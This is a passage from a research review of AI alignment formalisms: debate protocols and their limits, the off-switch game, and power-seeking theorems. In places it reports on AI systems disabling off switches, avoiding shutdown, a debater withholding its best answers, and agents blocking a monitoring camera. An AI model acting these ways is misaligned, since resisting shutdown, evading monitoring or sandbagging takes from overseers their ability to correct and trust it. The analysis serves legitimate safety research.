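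"Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem" concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, if the debaters run in polynomial time, debate covers only MA, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs that a fast randomized program can check.

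The experiments didn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because debaters with unlimited computing power could have found the flaws. Irving and others had pointed out the general problem years earlier. The experiments added evidence that people can exploit it in ordinary language, on questions unrelated to cryptography.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate for debaters with limited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post, explains that they treat human judgment as an oracle, a function that answers any question in one step but can't be looked inside. A task is a set of instructions that sometimes calls for a human judgment. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions include leaving out studies with clear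 methodological flaws.

Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for a judgment. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Even if the task calls for 10,000 judgments, the judge makes only a fixed number of them. The honest debater does little more work than the task requires, even if the opponent uses far more computing power.

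The drawback is that Alice has to write out the argument in steps a person could judge, and an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people would need a very long argument to verify. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take a person another 1,000 steps to check. A full transcript has a million steps. Alice could instead write only her 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob challenges, for a total of 2,000. But she could then assert 1,000 answers that neither debater knows how to check, with one of them false, and Bob couldn't tell which to challenge.

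The forum post explores a possible defence in which Bob gives Alice problems similar to her subclaims, with answers he has secretly planted. She would lose credibility if she couldn't solve them. The method works in some of the post's examples and fails in others.

### Estimating where the flaw is

In the next protocol, Bob estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced it to forum readers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the corrected theory. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. In each round, she earns a reward if she correctly predicted how Bob's new estimates would differ from his previous one. In the last round, the judge's answer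 replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can answer that one is false and each is equally likely to be it, which fits his view that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, the error is about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

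More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. His computing cost is a limited multiple of hers. If η is the advantage he allows her, and the debate has d rounds, her expected reward is at most

P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

An honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if she has a suitable argument, so over many debates honesty pays better than lying.

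An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε. Without a limit on ρ, a dishonest Bob could deny a true claim by lowering his estimate of each subclaim very slightly. So even an honest Alice loses on average if she has only an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

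The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given that the earlier ones are true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors of the paper, found the error and repaired the theorem by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead. The basic design of the protocol did not change.

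Another limit is that the proof's bound on how much computation Bob needs contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion with ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ with 99. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would build him, but nobody can run the procedure because each step requires the true answers. Training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee also covers only the average question, and it requires Bob to adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. Irving added in the comments on the 2025 post that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if Alice is much stronger.

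### Checking a sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these limits. Its example is an AI system that has written a social science paper. The paper claims that a modelling assumption is justified because a majority of 99 published studies support it and are correct. Alice marks 66 of the 99 as supporting the assumption. If the majority is against her, at least 17 of the 66 must be marked wrongly, since removing only 16 would leave her with 50, still a majority. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false claim.

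The measure behind this, fractional block sensitivity, comes from the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, such that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. In the example, each of the 66 studies gets a weight of 1/17 and the other subclaims get zero, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. They also show that limiting ρ is equivalent to the corrected stability condition, so the new protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate.

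The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim she is defending.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

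If Alice's original claim is false, correcting the subclaims she marked wrongly would reverse the conclusion. Those subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together have a weight of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrongly marked one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each of the d levels, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that is at least one chance in 64. About 64 repetitions would catch a false claim 63% of the time, and about 300 would catch it 99% of the time. A complete check would cover 99³ = 970,299 claims. The saving depends heavily on how comfortable the majority is:

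| What Alice claims at each level | Fewest false subclaims that reverse the conclusion | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 are true and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 are true and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 50 are true and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true and all are needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

With the limit set at 4, Alice loses if she claims a majority of 50 to 49, even if she is right. She also loses with any argument that needs all 99 parts to be correct, such as a mathematical proof with 99 essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and keep debate for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

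The new guarantee holds for every individual question. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. But his role no longer requires an intelligent debater. He solves an optimization problem and picks at random, and a simple program could do both when subclaims are combined by majority vote. The method is now closer to an audit by random sampling than to a debate.

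#### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask questions of the human judge. For an argument with d levels in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, they give a checker the full structure of the argument, an honest Bob to help, and m questions. There is always some set of judgments that would reverse the conclusion if they changed, but changing them would shift the probability that the checker accepts the claim by at most m/ρ^d, because the checker is unlikely to ask about them.

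With ρ = 4 and d = 3, sixteen questions can change that probability by at most 25 percentage points. A checker that is right at least 90% of the time in both situations needs at least 0.8 × 64, or 52 questions, including any judgments that Bob predicts himself. The limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because the debaters have to work through all 970,299 claims even though the person answers only one question.

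The bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box, as all earlier debate theory had done. In classical complexity theory, the proof of IP = PSPACE avoids similar limits because the checker can use the internal structure of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible to do the same with human judgment, since that would amount to reading its code. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. One possibility is that judgments about similar questions tend to agree. The lower bound's proof lets any set of judgments change independently, so the bound wouldn't apply to a protocol that could rely on such regularities.

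### Was the obfuscation problem solved?

Beth Barnes, one of the researchers who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the mathematics of the 2025 paper. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the paper shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called its title misleading. The authors kept the title in the July 2026 version, although the abstract now says that they "mitigate" the problem.

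Barnes objected that the protocol only keeps the judge from being fooled, which a judge can always do by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and depend on every step, and she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) replied that most people who knew about the problem should still change their views significantly. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment.

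The 2026 results favour Barnes's reading. In 2020 she and Christiano wrote that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw. The new protocol does this random checking as efficiently as possible, and the lower bound shows that no method does better on fragile arguments when human judgment is treated as a black box. The theory has therefore made an informal limit exact but hasn't changed it much.

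How much this matters depends on how often true claims have robust arguments. Barnes thought her human debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also cited Christiano's example of a case where robust arguments seem hard to find. A model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short argument for the translation that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and Irving achieved stability by collecting many independent pieces of evidence, but they questioned whether a judge shown even three pieces could tell if they were independent.

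### What the experiments tested

Most experiments with language models have tested whether debate helps a weaker judge, which is not the question the theorems answer. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024, including one by Akbir Khan and co-authors and another by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges check other models' answers more accurately. In his discussion with Barnes, Irving said that experiments since the original paper had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained human judges, where success means getting the right answer very reliably, not just beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

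The largest training run that Li and colleagues connect with debate is DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism, a method they call "debate-like". It's doubtful that the run supports the recursive theory, because a mathematical proof fails if any essential step is wrong, so its sensitivity is high. The method is closer to doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out the whole argument and Bob looks for a mistake in it. DeepSeek's researchers also may not have taken the idea from the alignment literature.

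In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate directly, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test about long passages. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters. The prover defended a claim that a given answer was correct. Two larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking the last subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

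In each of up to 100 training rounds, they adjusted the estimator to make its probabilities more accurate. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. The estimator's accuracy stayed close to 60%, and its errors fluctuated about as unpredictably at the end as at the start. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve, and the 8-billion version took four days to run 120 rounds.

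A sample debate from the 3-billion version suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, the next had little to do with the first, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time. Without a sensible decomposition, neither model had much to learn from.

Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation. They write in their abstract that the agents came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The curves don't support that claim, since a prover whose policy has barely changed hasn't learned to exploit anything. A simpler reading is that the models were too weak to play the game. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates and didn't test for hidden flaws. They also don't report how often the trained system chose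 the right answer, and they trained the estimator only for accuracy, whereas in the theory it minimizes the prover's reward.

Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about prover-estimator debate with capable models. It does show that a theorem about equilibrium doesn't give a developer a way to reach one. Brown-Cohen and Irving called how to reach the equilibrium the biggest empirical question when they introduced the protocol. The 2026 sampling protocol might be easier to train, because honesty doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, but Li and colleagues analyzed it only in theory.

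### Outside use and safety cases

Debate theory has attracted people from outside the group that started it. Li, Xun and Chen, complexity theorists at universities, wrote with Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and added substantially to his results. Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi worked separately in 2026 on protocols that need only one AI system. One of their conditions is that the computation tolerates a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle. Li and colleagues show that this tolerance implies a limit on sensitivity, so the two groups arrived at closely related conditions.

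In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) apply debate theory's model of human judgment as an oracle to privacy. In their example, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to decide whether the person is fit to work at heights, and the employer wants to know that the conclusion is correct without seeing the records. They prove that no protocol with a single AI system can guarantee this for every computation, and they extend the result to debate, even if only the honest debater has the records. Debate isn't their main subject, so this is outside use of debate theory's model more than of its protocols. They also call the need for one honest debater a strong assumption, and offer an alternative in which the physician signs each judgment cryptographically.

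The most direct way to use debate in practice would be in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched one in 2025. According to Guan and Hou, the sketch proposes fine-tuning a pre-trained language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements, but doesn't report doing so. In a safety case, a theorem such as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' would support the step from "training reached an equilibrium" to "the system's answers are mostly correct". Evidence that training reached an equilibrium would have to come from experiments, and Guan and Hou's attempt doesn't provide it.

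Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch still "has a lot more holes to fill". AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists several. A debater might withhold its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Most real arguments contain at least one fragile step, such as interpreting the question, where a single mistake can ruin an otherwise robust argument.

People also make systematic errors. A commenter on the 2025 post imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which to pursue, so she could steer every debate towards a claim the judges will get wrong. If Bob predicts the judges' mistake, his estimates become inconsistent with each other, and if he doesn't, he loses in the final round. Irving replied that this is a big issue and can make the answer wrong even if people judge every step and there is no debate.

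## Do descriptions of real setups last longer than theories of ideal agents?

The theory of debate became easier to apply as researchers stopped assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. This suggests that some formalisms last because they describe a real training setup and so attract users, whereas theories of perfect agents lose users.

A descriptive formalism describes what a given training setup rewards. Its inputs are facts that a developer can look up or measure, such as which rewards the training code credits to which action. Overoptimization curves are one example. An idealized formalism specifies how a perfect agent would reason or act, in the hope that real systems will come to resemble it. Tiling agents and logical induction are examples.

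Some formalisms combine a description of a real setup with a theory of ideal agents. Developers can draw the arrows of a causal influence diagram from their own training code, but incentives are defined in terms of optimal policies. Trained agents may not be optimal, so they may not act on an incentive even when the diagram is correct, as in the auction game from the MONA experiments.

The distinction between describing real setups and theorizing about ideal agents also fits the earlier cases imperfectly. The Goodhart taxonomy is descriptive, but technical papers use it mostly as vocabulary. The 2018 debate theorem is highly idealized, and complexity theorists from outside the original group are still improving on it. Assistance games and the power-seeking theorems are a further test because both started as theories of optimal behaviour, so both should have faded if descriptions of real setups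 do last longer.

### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes this reward as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes the person's goal, which the person knows but the robot cannot observe. For example, a robot that fetches drinks might know that it should bring whatever the person wants, but have to learn from the person's actions whether that is tea or coffee.

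In the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues studied, the best result was an agent that didn't care whether anyone switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a robot with a positive reason to keep its off switch working in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot doesn't know the value U that an action would have for a person. It can act at once, which earns U, switch itself off, which earns 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

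Suppose the robot's estimate of U is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Acting is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the robot waits, a person who knows U allows the good half of the possibilities and stops the rest. The good half is worth 0.80 on average, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. In general, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

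where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reason is the same one that makes free information worth having. The person's decision tells the robot whether U is above or below zero.

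This works only if the decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would yield some fraction of E[U], which is never better than both acting and stopping.

People make mistakes, so the paper also models a noisy person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more noise. With β = 1, the person allows an action worth 1 only 73% of the time, but allows one worth 3 about 95% of the time. The following values come from these formulas:

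| Robot's estimate of U | Act without asking | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a noisy judge (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Certain that U = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 3 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

With the noisy judge, a robot that expects the action to be worth 1 should wait only if it is very unsure of that estimate. Otherwise it does better by disabling the switch. Sometimes we would want this, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

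But the theorem relies on the robot's beliefs about U, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot is certain that U is 1 when U is really −5. According to the second row of the table, it acts without asking and loses 5, although even the noisy judge would have stopped the action 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work, but warned that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct.

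Designers can't fix this by making every robot very unsure. If the third row is true but they program the robot to believe the fourth, it will wait for the noisy judge and earn 0.87 on average instead of 1.00. In the paper's simulations, this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information. In the first row, a robot that could learn U exactly in another way would expect 0.40 from disabling the switch, learning U and then deciding for itself, compared with 0.21 from waiting for the noisy judge. The robot could also have evidence that the person lacks. If it has seen a test showing that the action is worth 2, but the person estimates −1 from their own information, a perfectly sensible person will press the switch and the robot will lose 2 by allowing it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024)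 extends the model to players with incomplete views of the situation.

#### Where the idea is now

Other researchers have revised the result without abandoning its core. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the formula for noisy judgment, which it describes as typically unrealistic. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot several people to serve, whose interests may differ widely. Impossibility theorems about voting then apply, and people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. The paper studies how far people are discouraged from misleading the robot when doing so means choosing a worse option for themselves.

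For years, the main obstacle was computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work handled about ten or fewer possible reward parameters in small two-dimensional grids, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant in a Minecraft-like world with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the person and the assistant both learn as they go. Its efficient algorithms approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable result. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most experts believe they are not.

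*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes perfect play, in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot and the robot interprets them as deliberate hints. Computing such strategies while the robot is running is still intractable in general, so the paper solves the special case in which a single step removes the robot's uncertainty.

Ordinary RLHF has little in common with the setup of the off-switch theorem, because training treats the reward model's scores as the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with no way to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of its guesses. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a policy trained with RLHF to accept shutdown.

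Assistance games began as an idealized theory, but they are still in use after ten years as a specification for training. *AssistanceZero* builds the game and trains a system to play it, so it doesn't need to show that an existing system resembles a player in the 2016 game. The off-switch theorem has been applied less widely, because it predicts what a robot will do only if the robot has the beliefs and the goal that the model assigns to it.

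### The power-seeking theorems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that such fears come from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically. Later papers usually cite the 2021 version.

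They work with Markov decision processes and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can pick one of three states to stay in forever has a power close to 3/4 when γ is near 1, because the best of three random numbers averages 3/4.

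The main theorems count reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a junction leading to three rooms, each of which it can stay in forever. It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so only its final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, every optimal policy avoids shutdown. The counts don't depend on the four numbers, so we can say that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown without knowing which one the designers will choose.

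Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for much larger environments with enough symmetry. In Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of final states within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

The paper states several limits on its results. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They concern where an agent ends up, and in one of the paper's examples seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They do not show that a power-seeking agent would take power away from anyone else. "Most" also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, while "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". At the fork, a designer who wants the agent to shut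 down can put the highest reward on shutdown. The theorem doesn't make that arrangement harder to write, although a good reward may be much harder to find in realistic environments.

The paper's closing discussion goes further than its theorems. It suggests that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and conjectures that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This interpretation helped the paper spread. A DeepMind researcher reported often sending it to reinforcement learning colleagues, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than earlier informal essays. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the paper among academic defences of concern about existential risk and notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on its model.

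#### What Turner later said

Alexander Turner, the lead author, has become one of the paper's sharper critics. When a LessWrong commenter told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, Turner defended the work by comparing it to the physicist's habit of starting with a spherical cow. He later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been very right and that ignoring the point had made his research much less useful.

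Turner's main objection is that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. He argues that in practice, reward is a signal that adjusts the network's weights during training, and the resulting system may pursue something else or have no single goal. An agent trained to reach one of the three rooms might learn to turn right at every fork. It would earn full reward, but we couldn't use the reward function to predict what it would do in a building with a different layout. Turner added disclaimers about this to the paper.

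Turner also replaced part of the theory. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, doesn't assume that agents are optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one outcome to the others. Consider a system that chooses among four final states, one of which is shutdown, with probability proportional to e^utility. One state has a utility of 2 and the other three have 0. If shutdown has the 2, the system picks it 71% of the time. If one of the other states has the 2, the system picks shutdown about 10% of the time. The system isn't optimal, but it still usually avoids shutdown in three of the four cases.

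This weaker version is useful because it identifies what to check in a real system, which is how the system's choices change when its goal changes. Turner thinks it applies better to trained agents. But he has also argued that no fact about the environment alone establishes instrumental convergence, because it depends on how an AI system turns goals into plans. When a colleague objected that Turner was undervaluing his own research on power, he answered that he could not imagine a future in which that work had made the difference in solving alignment.

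#### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad disputes a different step. He accepts that power helps with many goals but argues that this doesn't imply that agents will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own aims, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it. An argument for human extinction or permanent disempowerment must also show that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to the theorems.

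The fork shows that the gap exists. None of the 18 arrangements in which the agent avoids shutdown includes people it could harm, so they can't show how it would weigh harm against reward.

Thorstad's evidence that capable systems would not behave so badly is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible reasons. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system does when training rewards it for acting. In the MONA grid world, agents that optimized over long horizons learned to block the camera that monitored them. That result is more relevant to power-seeking than the theorems, although it comes from a toy environment. It also didn't require a count over all possible rewards, because the researchers knew the reward and could see that blocking the camera increased it.

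People who prove further theorems still use revised versions of these theorems, and the theorems are still often cited in arguments about risk. Their lead author has given up the original version as a guide to any particular trained system.

### The case for idealization

Defenders of idealized theory rarely claim that it describes present systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma and call it a model meant to "stand in for a wide variety of more complex scenarios". Turner and colleagues write that reinforcement learning research aims to move learned policies towards optimality, and add that "we expect the key conclusions to generalize". On this view, the theory is aimed at future systems, since methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones and researchers cannot experiment on systems that don't exist.

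Proponents also argue that engineers cannot solve a problem they are confused about, and they call the remedy "deconfusion". Before 2016, people argued about whether a machine would resist being switched off, but they had not agreed on their assumptions. The off-switch game reduced the dispute to two quantities, the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Proponents add that such work is cheap because it needs mathematicians rather than large computers, and that machine-learning safety research often investigates problems that theorists had named years earlier.

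Turner's critic replied that a simplified theory may exactly describe something other than the system it is meant to approximate. The optimal policy for a game with a finite number of positions is in effect a list of the right move in each position. Studying that list teaches little about how a player with limited time becomes good at the game, or about the mistakes such a player makes. Improving a learned system doesn't necessarily make it more like the list.

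Experiments could help decide between them. If idealization is a fair approximation, its predictions should become more accurate as systems become more capable. Researchers could give models of increasing capability many different tasks in settings they had not seen in training, and measure how often each model avoids shutdown when shutdown would interfere with the task. A rate that rises with capability across most tasks would support the theorems, provided that the tasks resemble those that designers really set. A flat or falling rate would count against them. The off-switch game predicts more specifically that a model should defer more when the user's wishes are unclear and less when the user is unreliable. Researchers could test this on a language model today. If models defer for other reasons, such as a habit learned from human examples, their behaviour should not follow the table above.

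Deconfusion is harder to test because almost any theory can make someone feel less confused. We can still apply the check proposed at the start of the report and ask whether later work would fail without the definition. The assistance game passes because *AssistanceZero* trains on it. Logical induction does poorly because the arbitrage tests for language models needed only much older mathematics.

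History has examples on both sides. Mathematicians worked out what computers can and cannot do before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one, but people gambled for thousands of years before there was a theory of probability. Both theories eventually succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of idealized theories developed for a future technology that turned out differently.

Defending a theory as a claim about future systems is least convincing when its proponents refuse to name a test for it. They could then postpone the date at which the theory becomes relevant each time a new generation of models does not behave as predicted. They can avoid this by stating in advance what level of capability should make the predicted behaviour visible. Turner and colleagues came close to doing so when they expected others to extend their results from optimal policies to learned ones. Retargetability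 is the first step in that extension, but someone still has to measure whether a given trained system has the property.

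## Did the lasting formalisms share other traits?

Assistance games and the power-seeking theorems both began as theories of ideal agents, and people still use both, so a formalism can last without describing a real setup. Three other traits might explain more: whether its authors tested it, whether it made a modest claim, and whether it resembled the way developers train systems.

The table compares nine formalisms on those traits as they stood at publication. Empirical contact means the original work reported an experiment that could have contradicted the theory. Modest ambition means the authors offered a tool for one kind of failure, not a route to aligning very capable systems in general. A formalism is close to real training if a developer of the time could have matched its mathematics to a training run.

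| Formalism | Empirical contact | Modest ambition | Close to real training | Outcome by late 2026 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents (2013) | No | No | No | Dormant, with a small revival | None clearly |
| Quantilizers (2016) | No | Yes | Partly | Absorbed under another name (best-of-n) | Outside use |
| Assistance games (2016) | No | Partly | No | In use after revision | Outside use, revision |
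| Logical induction (2016) | No | Partly | No | Dormant in alignment | None clearly |
| Goodhart taxonomy (2018) | No | Yes | No | In use as vocabulary | Outside use, loosely |
| Debate (2018) | Partly | No | No | In use after revision | Outside use, revision |
| Causal influence diagrams (2019) | No | Yes | Partly | In use after revision | Prediction, revision |
| Power-seeking theorems (2019) | No | No | No | In use after revision | Outside use, revision |
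| Overoptimization curves (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use | Outside use, prediction, revision |

None of the nine clearly passes the remaining test, which is whether the formalism affected practice. The quantilizer's bound applies to best-of-n, but there is no evidence that people who use best-of-n took it from Taylor, and the MONA paper advised developers not to use MONA yet.

### Empirical contact

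Only the overoptimization curves clearly have this trait, because the purpose of that work was measurement. Debate is a doubtful case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reported one experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed.

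The players in the experiment were a search algorithm with full access to the judge, so no debaters were trained. The players also couldn't lie about a pixel the way a debater can lie in a sentence. The team tried a game with human players too, about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but only informally. These experiments are at best a partial test of a theory about arguments in language.

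The off-switch paper's simulations score a no, because they only worked out what the model's own equations imply.

Four of the six formalisms still in use appeared without any empirical results. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave theorems and worked examples, such as a fitness app that recommends how many calories to eat, but no experiments. The two formalisms that did have empirical results, debate and the curves, both lasted, but two picked at random from the nine would both have lasted 42% of the time (6/9 × 5/8).

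### Modest ambition

Three of the four formalisms that score yes are still in use. Manheim and Garrabrant wanted clearer terms for failures of metrics, and wrote for people in public policy and machine learning as well as alignment. Everitt and colleagues showed how to identify possible incentives from a graph and warned that their method could overestimate them. The quantilizer is the exception. Its theorem guaranteed only a limit on expected harm, but the KL penalty that developers adopted provides no such limit.

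Logical induction and the off-switch game both score "partly". Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction a "partial solution", but they sought an account of good reasoning about every statement in a formal language. The off-switch game covers a single decision, but assistance games in general are meant to specify an AI assistant's whole task. The power-seeking paper scores "no" because its theorems cover most reward functions in a large class of environments.

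Debate is the clearest example of a lasting formalism with an ambitious aim. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that optimal play would produce honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". They described the PSPACE result as an analogy, which limits the scope of the theorem but not the aim of the method. One reason the work continued may be that they split this aim into claims others could examine separately: that lying is harder than refuting a lie, that training can find the equilibrium, and that debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) soon took up the theory, and mentions Kovařík's 2019 demonstration of how to train an image classifier through debate. Tiling agents were just as ambitious, but anyone continuing that work had to start from an agent that acts on proof.

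In the forum discussion *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one participant made the common argument that minds could take many shapes, so researchers should distrust claims about all minds and find out which shape AI development is heading towards. The reply was that today's systems may not be the final kind, because an AI could invent new AI paradigms. If so, a formalism that covers only one shape of mind could have many users now and stop applying later.

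### Closeness to real training

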